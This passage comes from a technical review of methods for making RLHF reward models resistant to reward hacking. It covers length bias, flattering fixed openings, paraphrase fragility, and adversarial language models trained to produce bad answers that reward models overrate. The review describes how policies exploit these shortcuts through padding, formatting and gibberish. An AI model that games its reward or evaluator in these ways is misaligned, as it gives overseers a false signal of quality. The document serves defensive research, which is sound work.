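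Results from training language models on these rewards are therefore more informative. On Stack, the model trained on the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the model trained on the ordinary reward in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, it won only 44%. The model trained on the reward from mismatched pairs won 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD, where its answers were longer than with the ordinary reward even though its reward correlated less with length.

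Surprisingly, the correlation on RLCD stayed at 0.62 after balancing. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models were unsure about most of them. The few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The researchers think a small set of easy pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training, which would leave length influential even in balanced data.

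### A second model that learns the shortcut

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, kept all the pairs and changed the loss. They used a product of experts, which researchers had developed for entailment models, to combine a 7-billion-parameter main model with a 560-million-parameter bias-only model. For a pair of answers, the standard form is equivalent to adding the two models' scores for each answer and computing the usual loss on the sums. As in the entailment experiments, the main model then learns mostly from the pairs in which the shortcut fails.

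Shen and colleagues relied on the bias-only model's small size and higher learning rate to make it learn something simple, rather than giving it the length of an answer. They also added random noise to the numbers that represent its input words, which obscures the meaning of a text but leaves its length intact. They trained both models together and afterwards used only the main model for rewards.

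They tested the method on two preference datasets, including one from Anthropic on helpful and harmless replies. The method had the largest effect on a language model first trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. On the first dataset, its replies grew from 513 to 689 characters on average with the ordinary reward, but only to 586 with the new one. On the second, they grew from 532 to 721 with the ordinary reward and to 617 with the new one. The method prevented more than half of the growth in both cases. The replies of two other language models grew by at most 40 characters with the ordinary reward, so there was less growth to prevent.

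Human raters preferred the new Alpaca-based model to the one trained on the ordinary reward, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties counted as half. The new model's replies were shorter, so any preference for length among the raters would have counted against it. However, the raters made few comparisons, and the new model's win rate against the model before reward training was only 54.2%.

The bias-only model picked up length. When Shen and colleagues trained a language model on its scores alone, the replies reached 684 characters, about as many as with the ordinary reward. But it must have learned other things too, because its accuracy was within one percentage point of the main model's at every model size tested (66.7% against 67.5% for the largest). Training may therefore have pushed the main model less to learn some real signs of quality. The main model also still relied partly on length,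 since the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.24 in one reward model and from 0.18 to 0.14 in another.

### ODIN's two output heads

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts both parts into a single network. A reward model normally turns a text into a long list of numbers, and then a layer called a head computes the score as a weighted sum of them. ODIN has a quality head and a length head, each with its own weights on the same list. Below, q and l are the two heads' scores, and w_q and w_l are their weights.

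ranking loss = −log sigmoid(q(better) + l(better) − q(worse) − l(worse))

length loss = |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length)

orthogonality loss = |w_q · w_l|

The ranking loss adds the two scores, as the product of experts does. Unlike the product of experts, this method also has a length loss, which trains one head's score to be uncorrelated with length and the other's to be strongly correlated with it. Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between a head's score and the number of tokens, calculated across a batch of training answers. If the heads' correlations with length are 0.4 and 0.5, the length loss is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If they are 0.02 and 0.95, it is −0.93, close to the minimum of −1.

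The orthogonality loss is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles, which encourages the heads to use different information from the shared list. Setting all the quality weights to zero would satisfy both extra terms without teaching the network anything, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of the weights. The complete loss is:

ranking loss + λ_L × (length loss on better answers + length loss on worse answers) + λ_O × orthogonality loss

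They set λ_L and λ_O to 1 and trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. After training, they discarded the length head and used q alone as the reward.

The Kendall correlation between reward and length, which compares two rankings, fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. Accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, but this average conceals larger changes in both directions:

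| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the longer answer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

If both kinds of pair counted equally, accuracy would rise from 63.1% to 63.9%. ODIN mostly moved errors from one kind of pair to the other and became only slightly better at telling good answers from bad ones. It still misranked more than half of the pairs in which raters had chosen the shorter answer. A correlation of zero across a whole batch doesn't rule out a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of the longer answers may also have looked better for reasons other than their length.

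Gao and colleagues lowered their speaking-test marker's correlation with length to the level found in human scores. ODIN is designed to reduce the correlation to zero, which is harder to justify if raters sometimes have good reasons to choose the longer answer. The small loss of accuracy on OpenAssistant suggests that this did little harm there, but Singhal and colleagues' results on WebGPT show that it can do much more.

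### Length and quality after training with ODIN

Chen and colleagues used the quality head to train Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. GPT-4 judged the answers and may favour long ones, so they ran many versions with different settings and compared the best results at each average length. At 210 tokens or more, the models trained with ODIN always scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward. Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens before this training.

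Training with the ordinary reward used extra measures, including a cap on rewards and a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token during reinforcement learning. The penalty improved results, but less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty being linear, which means it can't correct a more complicated relation between reward and length. ODIN kept answers from growing without the cap or the penalty.

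Eight college students also compared models' answers to 60 prompts, with the models matched for average answer length at roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred the ODIN-trained model at all three lengths, by the widest margin at the longest. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed level or rose slightly. Because the answers were similar in average length, the students' preference is good evidence that removing length from the reward helped the model improve in other ways, though only for one 7-billion-parameter chat model.

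The length loss uses only token counts. The quality head could therefore still give a higher score to a reply that opens by flattering the user or presents thin content as a neat list, since neither needs to change the length noticeably. Chen and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Their design could include an extra head for each unwanted cue, but the developer would have to know each cue and be able to measure it.

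### Separating relevant from irrelevant information without naming a cue

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid this requirement. Their model, CausalRM, compresses the network's list of numbers into a causal part of 128 numbers, meant to hold what determines human preference, and a non-causal part of 512 numbers, meant to hold everything else. The reward comes from the causal part alone. The training loss is:

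preference loss + a × KL(causal) + b × KL(non-causal) + c × reconstruction loss − d × adversary's loss

The preference loss is the usual loss on pairs. The two KL terms grow as the distribution of each part moves away from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each part can carry. The reconstruction loss measures how well the two parts together reproduce the original list, so that the network can't simply discard information. The adversary is a small extra head that is trained to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part. The rest of the network is trained to raise the adversary's loss, which should leave nothing in the non-causal part that helps predict a choice. Yang and colleagues set a, b and c to 0.001 and d to 0.05.

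Nothing in this loss marks length as irrelevant. When longer answers tend to win, length helps predict the raters' choices, so the adversary's term pushes length out of the non-causal part and the preference loss favours keeping it in the causal part. Only the KL term on the causal part counters this, and it limits all information equally. Yang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of information can be separated, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the irrelevant factors vary and the distribution of the causal part stays the same. The loss has no term for environments, so the case for CausalRM rests on its experiments rather than on the proof.

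To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to maths problems into bins by length and measured how much the average reward, on a normalised scale, varied between bins. They compared CausalRM with ODIN and with a penalty that makes the distribution of rewards similar across groups of answers, from *Beyond Reward Hacking* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025). Both of these methods were explicitly set up to remove length as a cue. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs ranked correctly, first on tests that resemble the training data and then on other maths tests.

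| Reward model | Standard deviation across length bins | Accuracy, similar tests | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| Penalty on differences between length groups | 0.09 | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| CausalRM without the split into two parts | 0.14 | 66.1% | 82.5% |

CausalRM's rewards were almost unrelated to length, and both the split and the adversary contributed to this. Another test makes it unlikely that CausalRM got its low standard deviation by giving every solution much the same score. When Yang and colleagues replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for an ordinary reward model.

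In the maths test, however, the ordinary reward models gave lower rewards to longer solutions, the opposite of the bias in chat, perhaps partly because harder problems need longer solutions. CausalRM's rewards did not vary with length on correct maths solutions, but this is weak evidence that it would resist padding in an essay or a chat reply, where raters tend to favour length.

### The test on flattering phrasing

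For dialogue, Yang and colleagues tested a different cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then training new reward models on this data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones, so it no longer indicated which was better.

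The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM reached 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. ODIN reached 66.7%, and the penalty on group differences, this time aimed at the phrase, reached 67.1%. On four other dialogue tests, CausalRM lost 1.1 points on average and the ordinary model lost 5.8.

This is better evidence than the maths test, because the phrase did predict the raters' choices in training, yet CausalRM's scores mostly didn't depend on it, even though nobody had specified the phrase as something to ignore. The phrase only signals willingness to help, although Yang and colleagues call it sycophantic. Sycophancy more often means agreeing with a user who is wrong. That agreement is part of an answer's content, and is probably much harder to separate from the answer's quality than a fixed opening is.

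A dialogue model trained on CausalRM's rewards also did better than one trained on ordinary rewards, winning 55% of comparisons judged by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, losing 12% and tying the rest. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not match the answers for length, so any length bias in the judge could have affected the result.

### When a guarantee is possible

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* gives conditions under which a method can provably separate an unwanted cue from everything else. It treats a text as the product of hidden factors, such as topic, tone and accuracy, and assumes that a perfect model could recover them all from the text. The first of its two main results applies when the developer knows the cue and can measure it. The factors then divide into those statistically independent of the cue and those that depend on it.

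By the theorem, a model that matches the data perfectly will recover the independent factors without mixing in the others. This requires any event that depends on the unwanted factors to differ in probability between at least two values of the cue. The theorem also covers factors that influence one another, which some earlier proofs excluded.

The theorem guarantees that the reward ignores everything connected with length, including qualities that people have good reason to value. If longer answers contain more detail, the method discards that detail along with the padding.

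The practical method, CARD, trains a network to compress a text into two sets of numbers and reconstruct the text from them. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the first set and the cue, whereas ODIN's correlation detects only straight-line relations. A small reward model then trains on the first set alone. In artificial data with known factors, the recovered numbers matched those factors with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

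The text experiments tested two cues other than length. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied the better answer in most of the training pairs. When the researchers varied how often this held in the test data, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the penalty on group differences. In the other, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were always positive in training and those that mentioned size were always negative. CARD's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model and 34% for the penalty. CARD was clearly more stable, but 60% is not far above guessing. The experiments also used small, older language models (BERT and GPT-2) and did not include training a language model on the rewards.

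The paper proves its second result, which covers unknown cues, but does not test it experimentally. The method uses differences between raters. It assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. With enough variety among raters, a model can then recover the factors that all of them use. These are the legitimate factors only if every rater considers all the legitimate ones and no unwanted factor influences every rater. Length may well break the second condition. If all the raters find long answers more convincing, the method cannot distinguish their shared bias from a shared standard of quality.

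## Reward models trained on rewritten answers

Developers can also train a reward model, without changing its design, on counterfactual pairs, each made up of an answer and an edited version of it. An edit that adds a factual error should lower the answer's score, and one that only rewords a sentence should leave the score the same. The pairs need no new human ratings, because the correct ranking follows from the edit. Three groups of researchers tried this in 2024 and 2025. One matched answers with other prompts, one paraphrased them, and one had a language model improve or damage them in one respect at a time.

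### Extra examples or a penalty

A developer who has an answer with a human score of s, and a paraphrase of that answer, can use the pair in two ways. Here f is the model's score:

added example: (f(answer) − s)² + (f(paraphrase) − s)²

penalty: (f(answer) − s)² + α × (f(answer) − f(paraphrase))²

Suppose s is 3 and α is 10. A model that gives both the answer and its paraphrase a 2 has a loss of 2 with the added example and 1 with the penalty. A model that gives the answer a 3 and the paraphrase a 2 has a loss of 1 with the added example and 10 with the penalty. The added example therefore favours the model that is closer to the human score overall, and the penalty favours the consistent one.

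For models trained on preferences, the two approaches can coincide. A developer can label two answers as a tie, which gives this loss, where d is the difference between their scores:

−½ × [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

With a tie label, the loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 1.127 when they are 2 points apart, so the label itself penalises the score difference.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of the two approaches in toxicity scoring. An ordinary model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Garg and colleagues swapped identity words in the training comments, then either added the new comments with the original labels or penalised the difference between the original and swapped comments' scores, which they called counterfactual logit pairing.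 For the 35 identity words used in training, the average score gap between swapped versions of non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.127 with added comments and to 0.002 with the strongest penalty. For identity words left out of training, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.087 with added comments and to 0.076 with the strongest penalty. That penalty also made the model miss 83 comments that the ordinary model had classified correctly. In 27 of them the identity word affected the toxicity, as it does in "That's so gay", so the swapped version should not have received the same score. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) had a language model rewrite whole comments instead of swapping words from a list.

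### Answers moved to another prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, created new pairs without rewriting any text. They shuffled a preference dataset so that each prompt also received the answers to two other prompts, and then labelled the possible pairs by three rules:

- Two answers to the prompt keep the ranking that raters gave them.
- An answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, even if raters had rejected it.
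- Two answers that both belong to other prompts tie.

For example, one prompt might ask how to boil an egg and another how to change a bicycle tyre. The egg answer is one plain sentence, and the tyre answer is a long list with bold headings. Each answer is preferred under its own prompt. Because the same two texts are compared both times, neither length nor bold type can explain which one is preferred.

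Singhal and colleagues had already added mismatched pairs of this kind, but only with rejected answers as the winners. For each prompt, the more thorough RRM scheme adds eight pairs that have a winner. Across the dataset, every answer wins four of these pairs and loses four, so no feature of an answer alone can predict the winner in them.

However, the original pairs stay in the training data. The longer answer won about 60% of them, and with eight balanced pairs for each original, it would still win about 51% overall. By this arithmetic, the augmentation weakens the length shortcut but doesn't remove it, although Liu and colleagues argue formally that it removes the influence of every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt.

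The researchers started with 700,000 pairs from eight public collections. The scheme produces 14 new pairs per prompt, including six ties, which was more than they wanted to train on. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of these and kept the pairs for which its predicted probability differed from the correct value by at least 0.2, using 0.5 as the correct value for a tie. This added about 1.7 million pairs, for a total of 2.4 million. The filter favours pairs on which the ordinary model's shortcuts fail, and in the final data the winning answers were shorter on average than the losing ones.

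Liu and colleagues trained the new model with the same method as the ordinary one. Both used Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and compared two answers directly instead of scoring each separately. They were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The new model's overall accuracy was 84.2%, up from 80.6% for the ordinary one. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where the differences between answers are subtle and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that there was less to correct in this category because surface features influence maths and coding preferences less, which would explain a lack of improvement, but this would not explain why accuracy fell.

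The clearest benefit was in best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The researchers measured the picks' length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers. With n set to 64, it was 40.5% for the ordinary reward model and 62.8% for RRM. RRM's picks averaged 1,770 characters, against 2,992 for the ordinary model. Without the length adjustment, the win rates were 57.6% and 63.0%, so a large part of the adjusted gain came from avoiding needless length.

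They also trained language models on pairs of answers that each reward model had ranked. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN, which corrects for length alone, and 52.5% with RRM. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM, at 8.39 against 8.31. The ties contributed little, since leaving them out lowered RRM's win rate only to 51.7% and raised its MT-Bench score to 8.44.

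Some shortcuts, unlike length, depend on the prompt. If an answer agrees with a user who writes that the Earth is flat, moving it to a question about eggs removes the agreement but also makes the answer off topic. Moving answers between prompts therefore can't separate agreement with the user from relevance, but it does work for fixed phrases. When Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers, the ordinary model later picked answers with that opening more often than RRM did.

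### Paraphrases that should score the same

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) first measured how fragile existing reward models were. They rewrote the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes add quotation marks or typing errors, others paraphrase the text, and a few target particular subjects. In one example, the prompt is a request to name two ocean animals, and the better answer changes from "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin".

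All ten high-ranking reward models tested lost accuracy under rewriting, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could pick the correct solution from the format alone. Swapping the two formats could lower a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Rewriting also changed the models' rankings. Of the seven models that scored each answer separately, the most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 kinds of rewriting.

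As a defence, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each answer in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated replies in open-ended conversations. They then trained one reward model with the paraphrases as added examples and another with the penalty at α = 10, using the two losses given above. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original and rewritten pairs.

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases added | Penalty |
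|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty did better than the added examples on rewritten pairs in every category, though by only half a point on safety. Wu and colleagues emphasise that it roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on rewritten pairs rose by 3.6 points, to a level not far above guessing. On safety, both defences left the model worse on rewritten pairs than ordinary training did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2, but that dataset has no coding or maths examples either, and reasoning improved.

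The penalty also helped with kinds of rewriting not used in training, sometimes more than it helped with paraphrases, which were used. On Chat Hard, it cut the drop on paraphrases only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, but the average drop on all other rewrites from 17.1 to 8.9. On reasoning, the drop on paraphrases grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points. The penalty may work partly by making scores less sensitive to any change in the text, which would also explain the lower accuracy on the original pairs.

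In best-of-64 selection, the answers picked by the penalised model beat those picked by the ordinary model in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be stronger evidence. Stricter control for length did not change the pattern.

Wu and colleagues designed their rewrites by hand and did not tune them to any model. They expect rewrites optimised against a particular reward model to do more damage. Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave only weak protection against deliberate attacks.

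### Answers improved or damaged in one respect

A paraphrase penalty teaches a model what to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, June 2025) introduced CROME, which adds pairs of answers that should receive different scores. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that make an answer to a prompt good, then rewrites answers along one quality at a time and tries to leave everything else unchanged. It improves answers that raters rejected and worsens answers that they chose, and the better version in each pair gets the winning label.

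One prompt in the dataset is a request for a table with two possible causes of global warming. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities. The answer raters chose explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. A less accurate version could omit that explanation and keep the rest of the table, and it should rank below the original.

CROME also adds neutral pairs. It takes two answers to the same prompt, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Some pairs contain only original answers, and others include Gemini's rewrites. For example, the two global-warming tables might become tied answers to a question about tax returns.

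Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Gemini produced roughly ten times as many quality pairs, and there were about as many neutral pairs as originals. The researchers applied the same filter as Liu and colleagues, which left a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original, or some 150,000 added pairs. The loss is:

preference loss on original and quality pairs + λ × tie loss on neutral pairs

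The preference loss is the usual one, the tie loss is the formula given above, and λ is 1.

The table compares reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read two answers together. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description. Figures from the rebuilt version shouldn't be compared with the original ones.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
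|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

All three did about equally well on pairs like those in training, so an ordinary test would not have shown CROME's advantage. CROME was 8 points ahead of RRM on rewritten inputs, but it was already 5 points ahead on unaltered ones. So about 3 points of its lead come from a smaller drop under rewriting, and about 5 from better performance in general.

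CROME, RRM and the ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers to RewardBench's prompts, and GPT-4 judged the picks in pairs. CROME's picks won 45% of comparisons with RRM's, lost 22% and tied the rest. The figures against the ordinary model were almost identical, which suggests that RRM's picks were no better than the ordinary model's in this test. Liu and colleagues, however, reported a large gain for RRM with a length-adjusted measure.

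Srivastava and colleagues also used WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, to measure how often each reward model picked a harmful answer to a harmful request. With 2 candidate answers to choose from, all three models did so between 32% and 33% of the time. With 32 candidates, the rate rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for CROME. With more candidates, the models also picked refusals to harmless requests less often, so all three were probably favouring compliance.

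### Cues that nobody has listed

CROME's main claimed advantage is that developers don't have to know which surface features a reward model might exploit. ODIN's designers had to specify length, and Garg and colleagues needed a list of identity words. CROME needs only a list of the qualities that should affect the score, and its neutral pairs are meant to teach the model to ignore everything else.

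The neutral pairs cover a wide range of features, since any difference between two answers, even one that no developer has noticed, appears in a pair labelled as a tie. But the ties occur only under irrelevant questions, so a reward model can fit them perfectly by learning to score off-topic answers equally, and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues' own example shows this limit. They write that if a model has learned to reward bullet points, training on the ties makes it do so only when the content is relevant. That would not stop an attacker who pads a relevant answer.

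CROME's resistance to surface features in relevant answers must therefore come largely from the quality pairs, or from some carry-over that the researchers haven't explained. The neutral pairs do help, because every version of CROME that included them did better than the version with quality pairs alone. In one alternative version, Gemini rewrites a rejected answer to match the quality of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style. The two then tie under their own prompt, so both tied answers are relevant. That version did best on reWordBench, while the version with irrelevant questions did best on RewardBench. This fits the idea that a model learns to ignore style in relevant answers mainly from ties between relevant answers. However, Gemini's rewrites didn't always match the quality of the chosen answer.

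A shortcut can also enter through the list of qualities. Gemini's list for the global-warming prompt included format, which was reasonable because the user had asked for a table. If Gemini also listed format for prompts where it didn't matter, CROME would train the reward model to favour it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* describes data augmentation like CROME's as often effective but somewhat ad hoc, and possibly lacking a formal guarantee of removing bias.

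Gemini's writing habits can add new cues. It writes the winner when it improves an answer and the loser when it damages one, so its general style should favour neither label if the filter keeps similar numbers of improved and damaged answers. Habits that differ between the two tasks won't cancel out. Making an answer more complete usually means adding text, and making it less complete means removing some, so length would predict the winner in those pairs much as it does in human preferences. Srivastava and colleagues include rewritten answers in the neutral pairs because they recognise that length can change along with clarity. They also cite an earlier finding that language models often change more than they were asked to, for example by making the tone more formal or removing HTML tags. A developer could look for such habits by training a bias-only model on the rewritten pairs and checking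 how often it identifies the winner from length or tone alone.

Their mathematical argument leaves this problem out because it assumes that changing a quality never changes an irrelevant feature. This rules out an answer that grows longer as it becomes more complete. The argument shows that, in a simplified setting, the error in what the model learns about quality grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant features.

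The choice of rewriting model also affects the results. When Srivastava and colleagues used the smaller Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini, CROME's accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It was still ahead of RRM, but its lead on reWordBench shrank from 8 points to 3. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the rewriter's knowledge, though more than half of the reWordBench lead depended on the better rewriter. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how well CROME resists surface features very unlike those in its training pairs.

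### How the gains compare across studies

Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM for their comparison, so their study is a partial replication. They used only UltraFeedback, whereas Liu and colleagues had combined eight collections. The table shows how many percentage points RRM gained or lost on RewardBench relative to an ordinary reward model.

| Category | Liu and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues, answers compared directly | Srivastava and colleagues, answers scored separately |
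|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Chat Hard | +14.0 | +7.4 | +10.3 |
| Safety | +5.4 | −2.8 | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | −4.0 | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| Average | +3.5 | +1.3 | +4.3 |

Scores on Chat Hard improved every time. The effects on safety and reasoning were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they probably depend more on the data and the type of model than on the moved answers. CROME's advantage over RRM was also uneven. When the models scored answers separately, CROME was 10.9 points better than RRM on safety but 3.3 points worse on Chat Hard.

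Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, object that RRM and CROME only add data and never measure how well an answer reflects its prompt. They trained a decoder, a simple model that tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Its training data had 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models, so that one writer's habits would tend to average out. Habits that all the writers share would not. The decoder's reconstruction error, e, then enters the reward model's loss, where r is the reward:

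−log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse) + k × [e(better) − e(worse)])

When the two rewards are equal, the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference has magnitude 0.73 if the answer that raters chose reflects the prompt better than the other answer (the last term is −1), and 0.27 if it reflects the prompt worse (the last term is +1). The reward model therefore learns more from choices that the prompt helps to explain.

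The decoder gave an original answer a lower error than a restyled copy in 87.7% of cases, but its accuracy was near 50% when telling chosen answers from rejected ones. So it can detect some changes of style but can't rank answers by quality. It also has trouble with safety, because a refusal looks off topic compared with an answer that complies with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen answer's error is too far above the rejected one's.

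Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. CROME reached 87.8%, and Liu and colleagues reported 84.2% for RRM. These scores don't show which method is best, because the three studies used different training data and their ordinary reward models, all built on Gemma-2-9B, also scored differently (83.2%, 81.2% and 80.6% respectively).

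## Scoring models retrained on the exploits found against them

Wu and colleagues did not tailor their rewrites to any particular reward model, but a language model in training adapts its answers to the reward model that scores them. Reward hacking is therefore a successful adaptive attack, even though nobody has instructed the language model to exploit the reward model.

A developer can run the same kind of search deliberately in a loop. They optimise texts against the scorer, collect the bad texts it rates highly, retrain it to score them lower, and optimise against it again. Without the last step, the developer knows only that the scorer rejects the old exploits. Five studies published between 2022 and 2026 each carried out at least part of this loop.

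### Wrong numbers in machine translations

COMET is a neural model that scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a human translation. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for its weaknesses by using its scores to choose translations. For about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German, they randomly sampled 100 candidate translations per sentence from a translation model. They used COMET to score each candidate against each of the others in place of a human translation, then chose the candidate with the highest average score.

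The winning translations often contained wrong numbers or names, even when most of the other candidates had the right ones. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers by hand and found that 7.2% were wrong in translations chosen with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% in those chosen with the 2021 version. The figures were 4.4% and 4.6% for two older metrics that count matching words or characters.

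An earlier test did not reveal COMET's weakness with wrong numbers. It compared a correct translation with a version with swapped numbers, and COMET mostly preferred the correct one. In the search, however, the candidates differed in many ways at once, and COMET apparently gave a wrong number too little weight relative to other errors.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained the 2020 version with added synthetic examples and repeated the search. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for how well the numbers in the chosen translations matched the source and the names matched a human translation. Human translations score below 100 because the automatic check counts some correct versions, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", as errors.

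| Translation chosen by | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 93.2 | 93.5 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| COMET before retraining | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET after retraining | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Retraining closed about 80% of the gap to the human translator for numbers in translations into English, but only 14% to 27% of the gap in the other three columns. These scores cover only the two weaknesses the researchers already knew about, so they would not reveal a new one.

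### A language model trained to fool a reward model

COMET could only choose among translations that another model had written. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went further and trained a language model to write bad answers that a reward model would overrate. Their method, Adv-RM, needs an automatic way to recognise a bad answer, because the target reward model gives it a high score. It uses a second reward model for this:

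attack reward = target's score − λ × second model's score, if the target's score is above a threshold

attack reward = target's score − a large constant, otherwise

The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues scaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward is 21 for an answer that gets 1 from the target and −2 from the second model, but −9 for an answer that gets 1 from both. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.

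They first tested the attack in a simulation, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the answer above average and the 70-billion-parameter model scored it near the very bottom of the range for ordinary answers. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while two older attacks, which swap synonyms or change the style of a text, succeeded on none.

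The attack also worked on three leading public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the higher-scored answer was the worse one in 79% to 100% of the pairs they judged, depending on the model. The exploits were crude ones such as repetition, gibberish or missing punctuation, and those that worked on one model seldom worked on another. For one of the models, humans confirmed 83% of the attacks but a judge built on Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, perhaps because it also overrated some of the bad answers.

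To retrain a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues kept only bad answers on which the target and the second model disagreed far more than on ordinary answers. They paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, and language models trained on the new rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

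The two rounds tripled the total amount of computation. They used reward models with 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how many rounds the larger public models would need. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the bad answers were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them.

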